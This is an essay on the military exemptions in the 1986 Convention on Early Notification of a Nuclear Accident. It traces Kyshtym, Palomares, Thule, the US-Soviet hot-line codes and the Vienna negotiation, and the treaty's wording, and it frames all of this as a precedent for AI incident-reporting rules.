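# Military exemptions from nuclear accident notification and what they imply for AI incident reporting

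## The duty to notify, and military accidents before 1986

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention) in September 1986 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that it stays peaceful. The treaty requires states that join to promptly warn others of certain nuclear accidents whose radioactive releases may cross a border. This duty covers a list of facilities and activities. States may choose whether to report accidents outside the list, most importantly those involving nuclear weapons.

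Since 2024, lawmakers have been writing comparable duties for AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Several of these rules exclude military and national-security uses. The nuclear treaty looks like a precedent for these exclusions, but how good a precedent depends on what its negotiators left out in 1986 and why. By then, governments had spent thirty years deciding case by case whom to tell about accidents in their weapons programmes.

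### What early warning is for

A radioactive cloud can take hours or days to reach the next country, and many protective measures must start before it arrives or soon after. Iodine tablets keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid only if people take them around the time of exposure. Farmers can bring cattle indoors before rain washes the iodine onto the grass and it gets into their milk. The government downwind can order these measures, but it doesn't know when the release began, what is in it, or whether it has stopped. The government upwind knows this or has the best chance of finding out. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in the IAEA's *On early notification* (2019), says that states should share information as early as possible so that the consequences across borders "can be minimized".

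The idea is not unique to nuclear energy. In *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, an article in the IAEA's Bulletin in autumn 1986, Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh compared it with the warnings that many countries already gave of typhoons, failing dams and leaks from toxic gas stores. In a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries answered that they might not be able to deal with a major radiation accident alone, according to *International Nuclear Safety* (1985), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

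Chernobyl led governments to turn advice on notification into law. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and Moscow warned no one. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms with contaminated shoes. Swedish diplomats made inquiries, and that evening the Soviet news agency issued a statement of a few sentences. Guidance on cross-border warning had been available for years, but Collins and two colleagues, all IAEA officials, thought most governments had filed it away as something nice to have that they would probably never need. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for a binding text, and by 27 October the Convention was in force.

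The case for warning is the same whether the source is military or civilian. Radioactive iodine from a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs harms a child's thyroid in the same way as iodine from a power station. Any reason for treating military accidents differently must therefore come from the harm disclosure could do, which depends on the details disclosed. The time of a release and the wind direction are rarely secret, but the location may be if the accident involved a weapon whose presence there was secret. The quantity and isotopic mix of the plutonium may reveal something about the weapon's design.

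### What the IAEA may and may not do

The IAEA, which governments chose to host the treaty, has modest powers. Its Statute, approved by states in 1956 and reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), directs it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not further "any military purpose". The IAEA may write safety standards, but it can apply them only to its own operations, to projects it assists, and elsewhere at the request of the state or states concerned. ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames explain in *International law and nuclear energy* (1995) that the standards are only recommendations outside assisted projects. The Statute's provision on information is weaker still, under which members "should" supply whatever they judge helpful. Before 1986, then, the IAEA had no general power to make a government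 report an accident at any plant, civil or military.

The Statute's peaceful mandate forbids the IAEA to let its assistance serve military ends, but it does not ban the agency from receiving a warning about a military accident and passing it on. Warning dairy farmers downwind would not, on any ordinary reading, further a military purpose. The clause on safety standards also lets a state invite the IAEA to apply them to "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy", without limiting these to peaceful ones. The obstacle was probably more practical than legal. The IAEA worked with civilian ministries and plants, so a defence ministry that had lost a bomb had little reason to think of contacting it.

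### Scope exemptions, content exemptions and separate channels

Governments that accept a duty to report but want to keep some information secret have used three devices. A scope exemption removes a whole class of facilities, users or activities from the duty. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, for example, requires its parties to report on land-based civil nuclear power plants, which excludes submarine reactors. A content exemption keeps the duty but lets the reporter withhold sensitive details, as France and West Germany agreed in 1981. A separate channel is a confidential route, often between two governments, for notices that they would not give openly. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed in 1976 to use coded hot-line messages.

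These arrangements differ greatly in what people downwind learn. They hear nothing under a scope exemption, while a content exemption still lets them learn that something has happened and roughly what to do about it. A separate channel helps them only if their own government receives the notifications.

The Franco-German accord settled in a page and a half the problem that delegates would face in Vienna five years later. The German text is in the IAEA's *Bilateral, Regional and Multilateral Agreements Relating to Co-operation* (1990). Article 1 obliges each government to inform the other without delay of incidents or accidents that result from civil activities and could have radiological effects across the border. Article 12 applies the same procedure to events that Article 1 does not cover. Since Article 1 covers civil activities, these other events must be largely military. Article 12 exempts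 only data under military secrecy.

Under the Franco-German accord, alarm centres in the border regions must be able to receive and pass on messages around the clock, and officials test the lines at least once a year. A notice has to give the time, place, type and cause of the event, the nature of the release and if possible its quantity, and the weather and water conditions that will carry it. France had signed an agreement with Switzerland in 1979 that contained the same Article 12, and Collins and colleagues drew attention to both agreements because France was a nuclear-weapon state. One weakness is that each government decides what counts as a military secret, and the Franco-German accord gives the other side no way to contest the decision. But the secrecy provision covers only data, so a French government that had an accident with a warhead near the Rhine could have withheld the warhead's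 design but would still have had to notify Bonn of the accident.

### Kyshtym, Palomares and Thule

Arrangements like that were rare, and the worst military accident of the period shows what happened without them. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling failed at the Mayak plant in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its bombs. The accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on public maps, because the plant's own town was left off them. The explosion released roughly 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the plant, but about a tenth drifted away in a cloud that contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. A local newspaper said the glow in the night sky was the northern lights. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 villagers, mostly without telling them why.

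The Soviet government told no other government about the accident. The CIA had gathered reports of it by around 1960 but kept them secret. Critics later suspected that the agency wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, which is plausible but hard to prove. Readers in the West learned of the disaster in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. As far as anyone has established, the serious fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, so the people who most needed a warning were Soviet citizens, and a duty to warn other states might not have applied.

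The American accidents at Palomares and Thule happened on allied soil. Both arose from the US Air Force's practice of keeping bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air at all hours, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers, a B-52, collided with its tanker aircraft above the village of Palomares, on the south-eastern coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. Three of the four bombs came down on land, where the conventional explosive in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the fields. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took eighty days to recover it.

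The American ambassador informed the Spanish foreign ministry the same day, but the public learned the details more slowly. The Air Force conceded after a few days that the bomber had carried unarmed nuclear weapons. The US government acknowledged only at the beginning of March that one was still missing. Reporters had long since noticed a fleet searching for something, so there was little left to keep secret. American troops needed Spain's consent to search its farmland and ship away contaminated soil, and Spain used this leverage to bar further flights with nuclear weapons over its territory.

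On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of an American B-52, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the runway at Thule, an American base in north-west Greenland. The conventional explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the ice. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which had declared in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its soil. The American government promptly informed the Danish government, and the Pentagon announced within a day or so that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons. The two governments then organised the clean-up together, and the Air Force ended the airborne alert flights.

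In these three cases, the size of the danger was a poor predictor of who heard about it. Kyshtym released far more radioactivity than the two crashes together, yet the Soviet government could and did keep it quiet for over thirty years. The wreckage at Palomares and Thule lay in plain view on foreign territory, and the United States needed permission to recover it. Spain and Denmark learned what had happened because they were hosts, rather than because they were downwind.

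### Neither confirming nor denying

Since the late 1950s the United States has refused to say whether a given ship, aircraft or base has nuclear weapons, and Britain has followed the same practice. The military reason is that an adversary who does not know where the weapons are must treat every ship and airfield as a possible nuclear target. The refusal has to be uniform, because if officials denied the presence of weapons whenever there were none, declining to comment would reveal that weapons were present.

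An accident notice directly breaks that rule, because nobody can report a damaged warhead without admitting that a warhead was there. American practice allows officials to confirm the presence of a weapon when public safety requires it, which is more or less what they did in Spain and Greenland. But the government that owns the weapon decides whether to make this exception, and it usually does so after the event has become hard to conceal.

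Host governments have not always wanted to know whether an ally kept nuclear weapons on their territory. In 1957 the American ambassador in Copenhagen asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark wished to be told if the United States stored nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen replied, in an informal note that stayed secret until 1995, that the ambassador's remarks called for no comment. The Americans took this as permission. The ambiguity let Danish ministers keep an anti-nuclear policy at home while allowing American bombers in the Arctic, until one of the bombers crashed two days before a Danish general election. New Zealand, by contrast, turned away an American destroyer in 1985 because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons, and the dispute wrecked the two countries' alliance. The United States had thus shown, just before the Vienna negotiations,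 that it would accept considerable damage to an alliance to keep its policy of not disclosing this information.

### The hot-line agreements

The crew of the Thule bomber had been circling near the base to watch the early-warning radar, so that commanders would know at once if a Soviet strike had destroyed it. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the bomber command's headquarters in Nebraska would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time, which would have looked like the start of a war.

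American and Soviet negotiators took up this problem during their first talks on limiting strategic arms. The talks led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which the two foreign ministers signed in Washington on 30 September. Its preamble is about averting war, "including measures to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons". According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, each side undertakes to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, to notify the other immediately of certain dangerous incidents, and to announce in advance any planned missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. The agreement has no expiry date and was still in force in January 2020.

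A 1976 protocol shows most clearly how the notices work. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified US Department of Defense briefing for the White House, reproduces it. The two governments wrote the messages beforehand to save minutes. The sender transmits one code word and a number over the hot line, the direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, and the receiver looks up the full text.

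| Code | What has happened | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Informs, promises details |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have picked up unidentified objects | Asks for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Asks for urgent clarification |
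| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has strayed, or may stray, beyond national territory | Informs, promises details |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver's actions could be misread | Asks for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender's own actions could be misread | Informs, promises details |

A government that receives one of the three requests must urgently send any relevant information it has. If it receives one of the other messages, it sends the information it thinks necessary. The Pentagon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval.

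All six situations concern what the other side might think, and none mentions contamination or protecting a population. Even ATOM 111, the closest to an ordinary accident report, applies only where the incident "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Palomares would probably not have met that test, since nobody in Moscow was likely to mistake a mid-air collision over Spain for an attack. Even if it had, the message would have gone to the Kremlin, which would not have helped people living near the crash.

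France asked about joining the US-Soviet accident agreement, but the United States opposed letting third parties join. The National Security Council's *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement* (1972), a White House memorandum, records President Nixon's instruction to take no initiative and to have a statement ready that frankly explained this opposition. France instead made its own agreement with the Soviet Union, in identical letters that the two foreign ministers exchanged on 16 July 1976. The American Society of International Law reprinted the letters as the *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). The two governments also sent the texts to the president of the Security Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976* (1976), so the duty to notify was public, although any notice under it would be sent privately.

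That November a British MP, Frank Allaun, asked whether his government would propose something similar. The foreign office minister David Owen answered that the matter was under consideration (Hansard, 1976). Britain and the Soviet Union signed their own agreement on 10 October 1977. The UK Government's *Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987) cited the obligations in that agreement as a reason for modernising the line between London and the Kremlin.

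British ministers were open about the purpose. In Hansard (1984), John Stanley, a defence minister, described the London–Moscow line as available for any occurrence "which might be open to misinterpretation". In Hansard (1982), an MP asked what procedures Britain had for telling its NATO allies, and countries bordering the alliance, about the accidental release of a nuclear weapon. The minister, Peter Blaker, cited only the American, British and French agreements with the Soviet Union. Other arrangements may have existed, since allies had their own military channels, but his answer shows that the government had the Soviet Union in mind as the recipient of such notices. The first agreement of this kind to mention fallout was the one between India and Pakistan in 2007.

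These agreements still have some bearing on the argument over military exemptions. Three governments that would not tell port authorities what weapons a ship carried had agreed to inform their main adversary, within minutes, if one of their nuclear weapons might have detonated by accident. They accepted this disclosure because silence was more dangerous to themselves, and neighbouring countries downwind had no comparable leverage over them.

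### The 1985 guidelines

After Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board of Governors gave the drafters a text that had come from the civilian side. Experts from 19 countries had met in May 1984 to work out what neighbouring states should tell one another, and the agency published the result as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/321. The guidelines were not binding, but states could use them as a model for agreements with their neighbours.

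Its test for a reportable event is broad. States should give notice of an actual or potential release of radioactive material that has crossed or might cross an international boundary and "could be of radiological safety significance". The test does not depend on who owns the source or what it is for. The next paragraphs are much narrower. For practical purposes, the experts assumed a nuclear facility whose operator has an emergency plan with graded alert levels, and they called for immediate notice when the planning zone around the site extends into a neighbouring country. The information to exchange begins with the characteristics of the facility and the population living around it. Officials can prepare all of this for a power station but not for a bomber, which has no planning zone and may crash anywhere.

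The guidelines neither include nor exclude military sources, and they contain no exception for military secrets like the one in the French accords. Under the guidelines, states should keep the information they exchange confidential, which might have reassured a defence ministry, but the public on both sides of the border should also learn of an emergency at the same time. Experts or observers from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all took part, and the published text does not show whether any of them raised the subject of military sources. The experts did add that states might wish to include other kinds of event in their arrangements, so two neighbours could have agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear warheads.

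## The 1986 negotiation over military and weapons accidents

The 1985 guidelines never mentioned military sources, and whether a treaty should cover them had not been settled when government experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July 1986. They had four weeks to draft one. The fullest record of their work is the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986, GC(SPL.I)/2), the report that the Board of Governors sent to the agency's General Conference. It contains the draft treaty, five rival proposals for its scope (Annex IV), a summary of the final meeting on 15 August (Annex V) and a closing statement by the chairman, the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom (Annex VI). It has no minutes of Working Group A, where the experts debated scope. The main evidence of what was argued there is therefore what the experts said on the last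 afternoon, when they had already reached a deal and were speaking diplomatically.

By then they no longer disagreed about military reactors. The American expert said that Working Group A had widely supported covering all reactors and fuel-cycle plants, whatever their use. The Swiss expert welcomed this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the coverage logical at the special session of the General Conference that met in September to adopt the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), he said that a neighbouring country did not care whether the hazard came from a civilian or a military installation. The remaining dispute was about nuclear weapons and nuclear tests.

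### The five proposals in Annex IV

Article 1 as adopted covers accidents involving six listed kinds of facility and activity, from reactors to the radioisotopes that power spacecraft, but the list does not include nuclear weapons. The article applies only if the radioactive release has crossed or could cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed dropping the list. Their joint text covered any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a party's territory or in any activity under its control. It did not name weapons, but it included accidents involving them, because a bomber on patrol is an activity under its government's control wherever it crashes. The joint text also had a wider geographic scope, since it counted contamination of areas outside every state's jurisdiction,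 such as the high seas. It is less clear whether the text covered weapons tests, because a test that goes to plan would not normally be called an accident, but Iran's delegate later said that it covered them implicitly.

Iran's proposal was the only one to name nuclear weapons and weapons tests. It applied to any nuclear "incident", a word Iran may have chosen to cover planned explosions. It also omitted the word "transboundary" and referred only to a transfer of radioactive material that could matter to other states. Iran's delegate told the special session that contamination could spread between regions in exported goods and through the food chain (IAEA, *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1987). According to the Iranian expert, two countries opposed full coverage, Iran then joined the group whose text did not mention weapons, and the same two countries rejected that text too.

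Austria, Italy and Switzerland were mainly concerned with when the duty to notify should begin. Their text also had no list, so on a plain reading it included weapons. Its main change was to require a government to notify others once an accident had led it to take emergency measures for its own population, even if nothing had yet crossed the border. The Italian expert objected that Article 1 let the government that had the accident judge whether the release would reach another country and whether it would be significant there. Some experts replied that the proposal exceeded the Board's mandate, which concerned accidents with possible transboundary effects.

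The Italian objection had some merit, because governments disagreed widely about what was significant. Blix pointed out that after Chernobyl, Britain and Sweden had declared milk unfit to drink at 2,000 becquerels of iodine-131 (the becquerel is a unit of radioactivity), Austria at 370 and the West German state of Hesse at 20. A government that didn't want to report an accident at a military reactor could choose a threshold high enough that the accident didn't count as significant.

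Mexico's proposal of 13 August kept the list and added a paragraph. For accidents outside the list, the parties would "agree not to act in a manner contrary to the objectives and purposes" of the treaty. According to the Indian expert, India, Argentina, France, Iran, Iraq, Spain and Turkey supported this wording after the joint text had failed. The wording didn't require notification, but it would have been binding. Because the treaty's whole purpose is early warning, a country downwind could have argued that silence about a burning warhead was a breach. This may be why the paragraph failed, though the record doesn't include a reason.

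Spain's proposal of 14 August came closest to the compromise that the experts adopted the next day. It would have applied the treaty to accidents involving a party's facilities or activities, and to any other accident that a party notified "as it deems appropriate". The first category, read literally, already includes warheads, but the Spanish expert explained that the proposal left the nuclear powers to decide how to notify some accidents. If a government chose to notify an accident, the whole treaty would have applied to it, including the rules on what information to supply and the duty to answer an affected state's questions. Article 3 as adopted provides only that parties "may notify" accidents outside the list.

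### The arguments for and against covering weapons

India's expert made the most detailed case for full coverage. Others in the working group had evidently argued that foolproof precautions made weapons accidents very unlikely. The Indian expert replied that, if so, the nuclear-weapon states had no reason to resist, because they would have almost nothing to report. The expert added that nobody wanted to breach national security, since the only requirement was immediate notice of an accident so that other countries could protect their people.

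The reply to the argument from rarity is good. The reply on security is weaker, because even a notice without details would have broken the policy of neither confirming nor denying. India also had little to lose, because it had tested a nuclear device in 1974 but had declared no arsenal.

Other experts considered how the public would react. The Austrian expert said that people facing the effects of an accident would care little about its source. The Swedish expert expected the public to ask why the treaty contained no clear duty to report releases from weapons, and accepted the omission "only with the greatest reluctance".

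France had nuclear weapons and was still testing them, but its expert called the limit on scope regrettable and said that France would have preferred to cover all nuclear accidents irrespective of their origin. The expert added that under the spirit of the treaty, each state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. France's 1981 accord with West Germany contained a similar content exemption, but the text drafted in Vienna did not, and an unwritten right to withhold information has no clear limit. A government could use it to withhold the notice itself, so France's support for full coverage committed it to less than it seemed to.

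The American expert gave two reasons for refusing. One was that reactors and fuel-cycle plants clearly posed the greatest risk to the public, while accidents with weapons, and radiation from tests, were not hazardous enough to need detailed treaty obligations. Palomares and Thule were indeed much smaller disasters than Chernobyl. But the size of the hazard cannot be the whole explanation, because Article 1 also lists radioisotopes for farming, industry and medicine, and many accidents with those would be less serious than plutonium scattered over a village.

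The other reason was national security. The expert said they had explained it on several occasions and did not repeat the explanation, so it is not in the IAEA record. The policy of neither confirming nor denying is an obvious candidate, but that is an inference. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, told the special session that it "appeared" that opposition from the defence services of certain countries had led to the exclusion of weapons. This is plausible, but it is also an inference, and Ramanna offered no evidence and named no country.

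Iran's delegate told the special session that only the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed the joint text and that the Soviet Union had later changed its position. In the same speech, the delegate accused the United States of wanting to use nuclear weapons against people struggling for their freedom, so the account needs corroboration. The Australian expert had independently said that three of the five nuclear-weapon states favoured the broadest possible coverage at the start and that the other two had since moved a long way. The American expert confirmed the claim about the United States. The evidence for the Soviet Union's early opposition is only indirect, and the Soviet expert gave no reasons on the last afternoon.

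Britain may have been willing to accept a mandatory duty but does not seem to have pressed for one. By elimination, it would have favored broad coverage along with China and France, and China's expert did claim to have consistently advocated it. But the British expert said that the voluntary clause was fully in line with a position she had frequently outlined.

The American expert described the supporters of wider coverage as "many - although not a large majority". Of the 38 experts who spoke at the final meeting, at least fifteen said they would have preferred a treaty covering weapons or all nuclear accidents, and several others had sponsored proposals to that effect. Some of them also raised disarmament. Iran proposed a preamble regretting the deployment of nuclear arsenals, Iraq's expert blamed the difficulty over scope on the failure to agree about nuclear disarmament, and the Swedish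 and Finnish experts called for a complete test ban. None of this can have made the United States more willing to include weapons and tests in the treaty.

### The compromise of 15 August

On the evening of 14 August, the chairman of Working Group A reported on its efforts to agree on Article 1, which was still in dispute. The next morning, several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try again. The chairman consulted those who had made the proposals and the experts from the nuclear-weapon states. By the time the final meeting opened at half past four, they had agreed on the one-sentence article on voluntary notification.

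The American expert then disclosed that until the previous day, the instructions from Washington had been to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit". The US government had now agreed to the new article, which the expert called a major concession. The supporters of full coverage gave up mandatory notification, partly because the American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts said that their governments would notify weapons accidents anyway. Van Gorkom asked the nuclear-weapon states to confirm these policies at the special session. In the closing statement, the chairman hoped for voluntary notice "limited only by the constraints imposed by considerations of national security", so the French qualification appeared in the appeal, though not in the treaty.

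Before approving the text, several experts put their own reading of it on record:

- Canada's expert took the words "exact location where appropriate" to mean that a government could be imprecise about the location of an accident but could not leave it out.
- The Dutch expert understood Article 1 to include any accident serious enough to set off extensive protective measures outside the site.
- Australia's expert said that "accident" included sabotage and terrorist attacks, and that governments should resolve doubts in favour of notifying.
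- Japan's expert hoped that states would treat the new Article 3 as a genuine legal obligation, which is hard to square with the word "may".

Some governments had made their consent depend on the scope of the treaty. Spain had repeatedly declared that it would not adhere unless the meeting accepted its proposals, but its expert joined the consensus on 15 August, citing the explanations from the nuclear-weapon states. Iran's expert had threatened to block the consensus but did not. In September Iran's delegate agreed to join the consensus on a new condition, that the nuclear-weapon states declare their readiness to notify releases from weapons and tests. Argentina's delegate told the same meeting that his government would consider whether those declarations made up for the "serious limitation" in scope. Italy also reserved its position, but it objected to the trigger for notification.

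All these threats and conditions came from governments that wanted a wider treaty. In the record of 15 August, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union threatened to stay out of a treaty that covered weapons. The American instructions were to oppose such a treaty, which is not quite the same as refusing to sign it. But because the meeting worked by consensus, sustained opposition would have been enough to keep weapons out of the treaty.

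### Whether the exclusion bought speed and participation

A common defence of the exclusion is that states could not have concluded a treaty within months without it. Several participants held similar views. The Austrian expert said it had become clear that a full-scope convention could not win consensus, and Japan's expert said that the sacrifices had gained universality. Ramanna said that the best should not become the enemy of the good, but also thought the treaty had "congenital flaws".

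The treaty was concluded quickly. Blix told the UN General Assembly that autumn that some 60 states had already signed the two conventions the experts had drafted, this one and another on emergency assistance. But its entry into force on 27 October is poor evidence that leaving weapons out saved time, because the treaty took effect thirty days after only three states had consented to be bound. Argentina's expert complained that this number was too low. Any three willing states could have brought a treaty covering weapons into force just as fast. The joint text was a single sentence, so drafting such a treaty would not have taken long either.

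The main constraint was that the meeting had to adopt a text by consensus, and the deadline put pressure on the United States as well. Its expert said that national leaders and the world's public urgently wanted the conventions, and that failing to go one step further would be irresponsible. The hurry after Chernobyl seems to have helped the supporters of wider coverage obtain Article 3. More time might not have won them broader coverage. The United States had proposed conventions on notification and assistance in 1981, but by its expert's account other countries were not ready to adopt them until the months after Chernobyl, and that readiness could have faded.

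The claim that the exclusion secured participation is stronger, though it concerns very few states. Most of the governments that spoke about scope wanted more coverage, so leaving weapons out did nothing to win their signatures and put a few of them at risk. But the exclusion may have secured the participation of the United States and perhaps the Soviet Union. That would have been a significant gain, because a treaty written in response to Chernobyl would have looked absurd without the Soviet Union.

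Participation grew slowly but became broad. ElBaradei and colleagues counted 74 parties in 1995. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136, including four international organisations, all five nuclear-weapon states, and India, Israel and Pakistan. Spain, Iran, Argentina and Italy are also listed, so all the governments that had held out over scope eventually joined. It is unclear how many of the nuclear-armed states would have joined a treaty that required them to report weapons accidents.

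The defence also assumes that the only choice was between full disclosure and no duty to report. None of the five proposals in Annex IV both required states to report weapons accidents and expressly allowed them to withhold military secrets. This is surprising, because France had accepted that combination in its agreements with Switzerland and West Germany, and its expert claimed at the meeting that the right to withhold was implicit. An express secrecy clause would have protected weapon designs, though not the policy of neither confirming nor denying. The treaty could also have covered every accident and let objecting states enter reservations, which are formal declarations by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. The experts decided on 15 August to include no article on reservations. Egypt's expert pointed out that general international law would then allow only reservations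 compatible with the treaty's purpose. An American reservation on weapons might well have failed that test.

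## What the adopted text covers and leaves out

The treaty that the experts sent to the special session has seventeen short articles, only a few of which determine which accidents a government must report. The full text, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), contains neither "civil" nor "military", although summaries often describe it as a treaty about civilian facilities. The word "peaceful" occurs only in a clause on settling disputes. Whether the treaty covers a submarine's reactor therefore depends on how one reads the rest of the wording.

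### The conditions in Article 1

Notification is mandatory only if every condition in Article 1 holds. One condition is that an accident has occurred. The treaty doesn't define "accident", but the word would not normally include a planned weapons test.

The accident must involve a facility or activity "of a State Party", or of people or companies under that state's jurisdiction or control. A navy is part of the state, so its vessels are covered by the words "of a State Party" wherever they are. According to the IAEA record of the final meeting, the American expert welcomed this rule because it gives the duty to notify to one government, the one likely to know most about the accident.

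The facility or activity must also be on this list:

- any nuclear reactor "wherever located";
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility;
- any radioactive waste management facility;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuels or radioactive wastes;
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and related research;
- the use of radioisotopes to generate power in space objects.

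The remaining conditions concern the release. Radioactive material must have escaped or be "likely" to escape, so an overheating reactor can qualify before it leaks. The release must also be one that has crossed or "may" cross a border and that "could" be of radiological safety significance for another state. These conditions require less certainty about effects abroad than about the leak itself, so a government that expects a leak must give notice even if significant contamination abroad is only possible.

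The words "another State" narrow the duty at sea. If a submarine sinks in mid-ocean and its reactor leaks, the contamination may never threaten any country, and then nobody has to report it. The word "transboundary" is a problem too because, as the Dutch expert pointed out, a release can affect another state without crossing a boundary in the legal sense. For example, if a foreign submarine leaks while moored in a harbour, the release starts and ends in the host's waters. Australia's expert thought the meeting had reached no common understanding of the term and had left its meaning to later practice.

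The government that had the accident applies all these tests itself, at least at first. Italy objected to this during the negotiation, and the Dutch expert pointed out that governments had the most discretion in judging what counts as significant and how likely another state is to be affected. Switzerland's expert wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define radiological safety significance in uniform terms, and Canada's expert also asked for clarification. The adopted text does not define significance or set a numerical threshold.

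No one else can declare that the conditions hold, either. The IAEA passes on notices but cannot demand one. Article 6 requires a government to answer an affected state's questions as far as is reasonably practicable, but only if it is already providing information under the treaty. A country that detects unexplained iodine therefore has no right under Article 6 to an answer from a neighbour that has reported nothing. It can ask for consultations only by treating the silence as a dispute under Article 11.

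### What a government must disclose

Article 2 requires two messages. The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what kind of accident has happened, when and, "where appropriate", exactly where. It must then promptly send whatever relevant information it has of the kinds listed in Article 5. These are:

- the time, location and nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
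- the cause and likely course of the accident, so far as they bear on the release across the border;
- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity, composition and height;
- the weather and water conditions;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
- the way the release will probably behave over time.

The government must keep this information up to date until the emergency ends.

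Most of the required information would embarrass a navy more than it would help an enemy. A government reporting a submarine accident would have to disclose that the source was a naval reactor and roughly where it was, but not the vessel's mission, the reactor's power or the fuel's design. A specialist might be able to infer something about the fuel from the composition of the release, but the government has to supply that only "as far as is practicable and appropriate". The hardest detail to protect is the position of a submarine on patrol, which relies mainly on concealment for its defence. But a submarine with a leaking reactor close to another country's coast may not stay hidden for long.

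Article 2 requires a government to notify the IAEA, so quietly telling one neighbour is not enough. Article 4 then requires the agency to inform all parties to the treaty, all its own member states and any other state that may be affected, which means a mandatory notice reaches adversaries as well as allies.

Under Article 5(3), recipients may use the details supplied under the second part of Article 2 without restriction, unless the notifying government provided them in confidence. According to Argentina's expert, this paragraph began as a promise that recipients would use the information in good faith to protect health, and not for political or commercial ends. It became a confidentiality clause during drafting, and the expert feared that it would hinder legitimate use. The American expert said only that the United States understood that national law would protect confidential information.

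Article 5(3) is narrower than the secrecy provision in France's 1981 accord with West Germany. That provision let a government withhold military secrets, whereas Article 5(3) only restricts what the recipient may do with information it has received, and it covers the details but not the initial notice. It also doesn't fit easily with Article 4, which obliges the IAEA to give the details to any party that asks and makes no exception for those supplied in confidence. A defence ministry might reasonably doubt that details it supplied in confidence would stay confidential.

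France claimed that every state implicitly kept a right to withhold information for national security. The drafters had considered sensitive information and dealt with it by limiting its use, so it is hard to infer a further, unwritten right to send nothing. However, the French expert stated the claim openly, and nobody is recorded as contradicting it at the final meeting.

### What Article 3 adds

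Under Article 3, parties "may notify" others of nuclear accidents outside Article 1 in order to limit the radiological consequences. The article doesn't mention weapons, and it applies equally to an accident at a civilian power station whose effects will stay within the country. Governments could already send such notices without a treaty, so the article matters mainly because it records that accidents outside Article 1 can also call for a warning, which is how the American expert had described it.

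Article 3 has even less legal effect than the word "may" suggests, because the treaty's other duties apply only to information supplied under Article 2. These include the duties to provide the information listed in Article 5, protect confidences and answer questions, as well as the IAEA's duty to pass notices on. A government that chose to report a burning warhead could therefore send one sentence and refuse to answer questions. If it sent details in confidence, the treaty would not require them to be kept confidential. The IAEA would presumably forward the notice, but Article 4 does not oblige it to.

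Article 2 defines a "nuclear accident" as an accident specified in Article 1, but Article 3 refers to nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not specify. This inconsistency probably arose because the experts inserted Article 3 on the last day.

### Whether military reactors are covered

Under the usual rules, lawyers interpret a treaty by starting with the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They use the negotiating record to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. This treaty covers "any" nuclear reactor, which in its ordinary meaning includes one that drives a submarine or makes plutonium for bombs.

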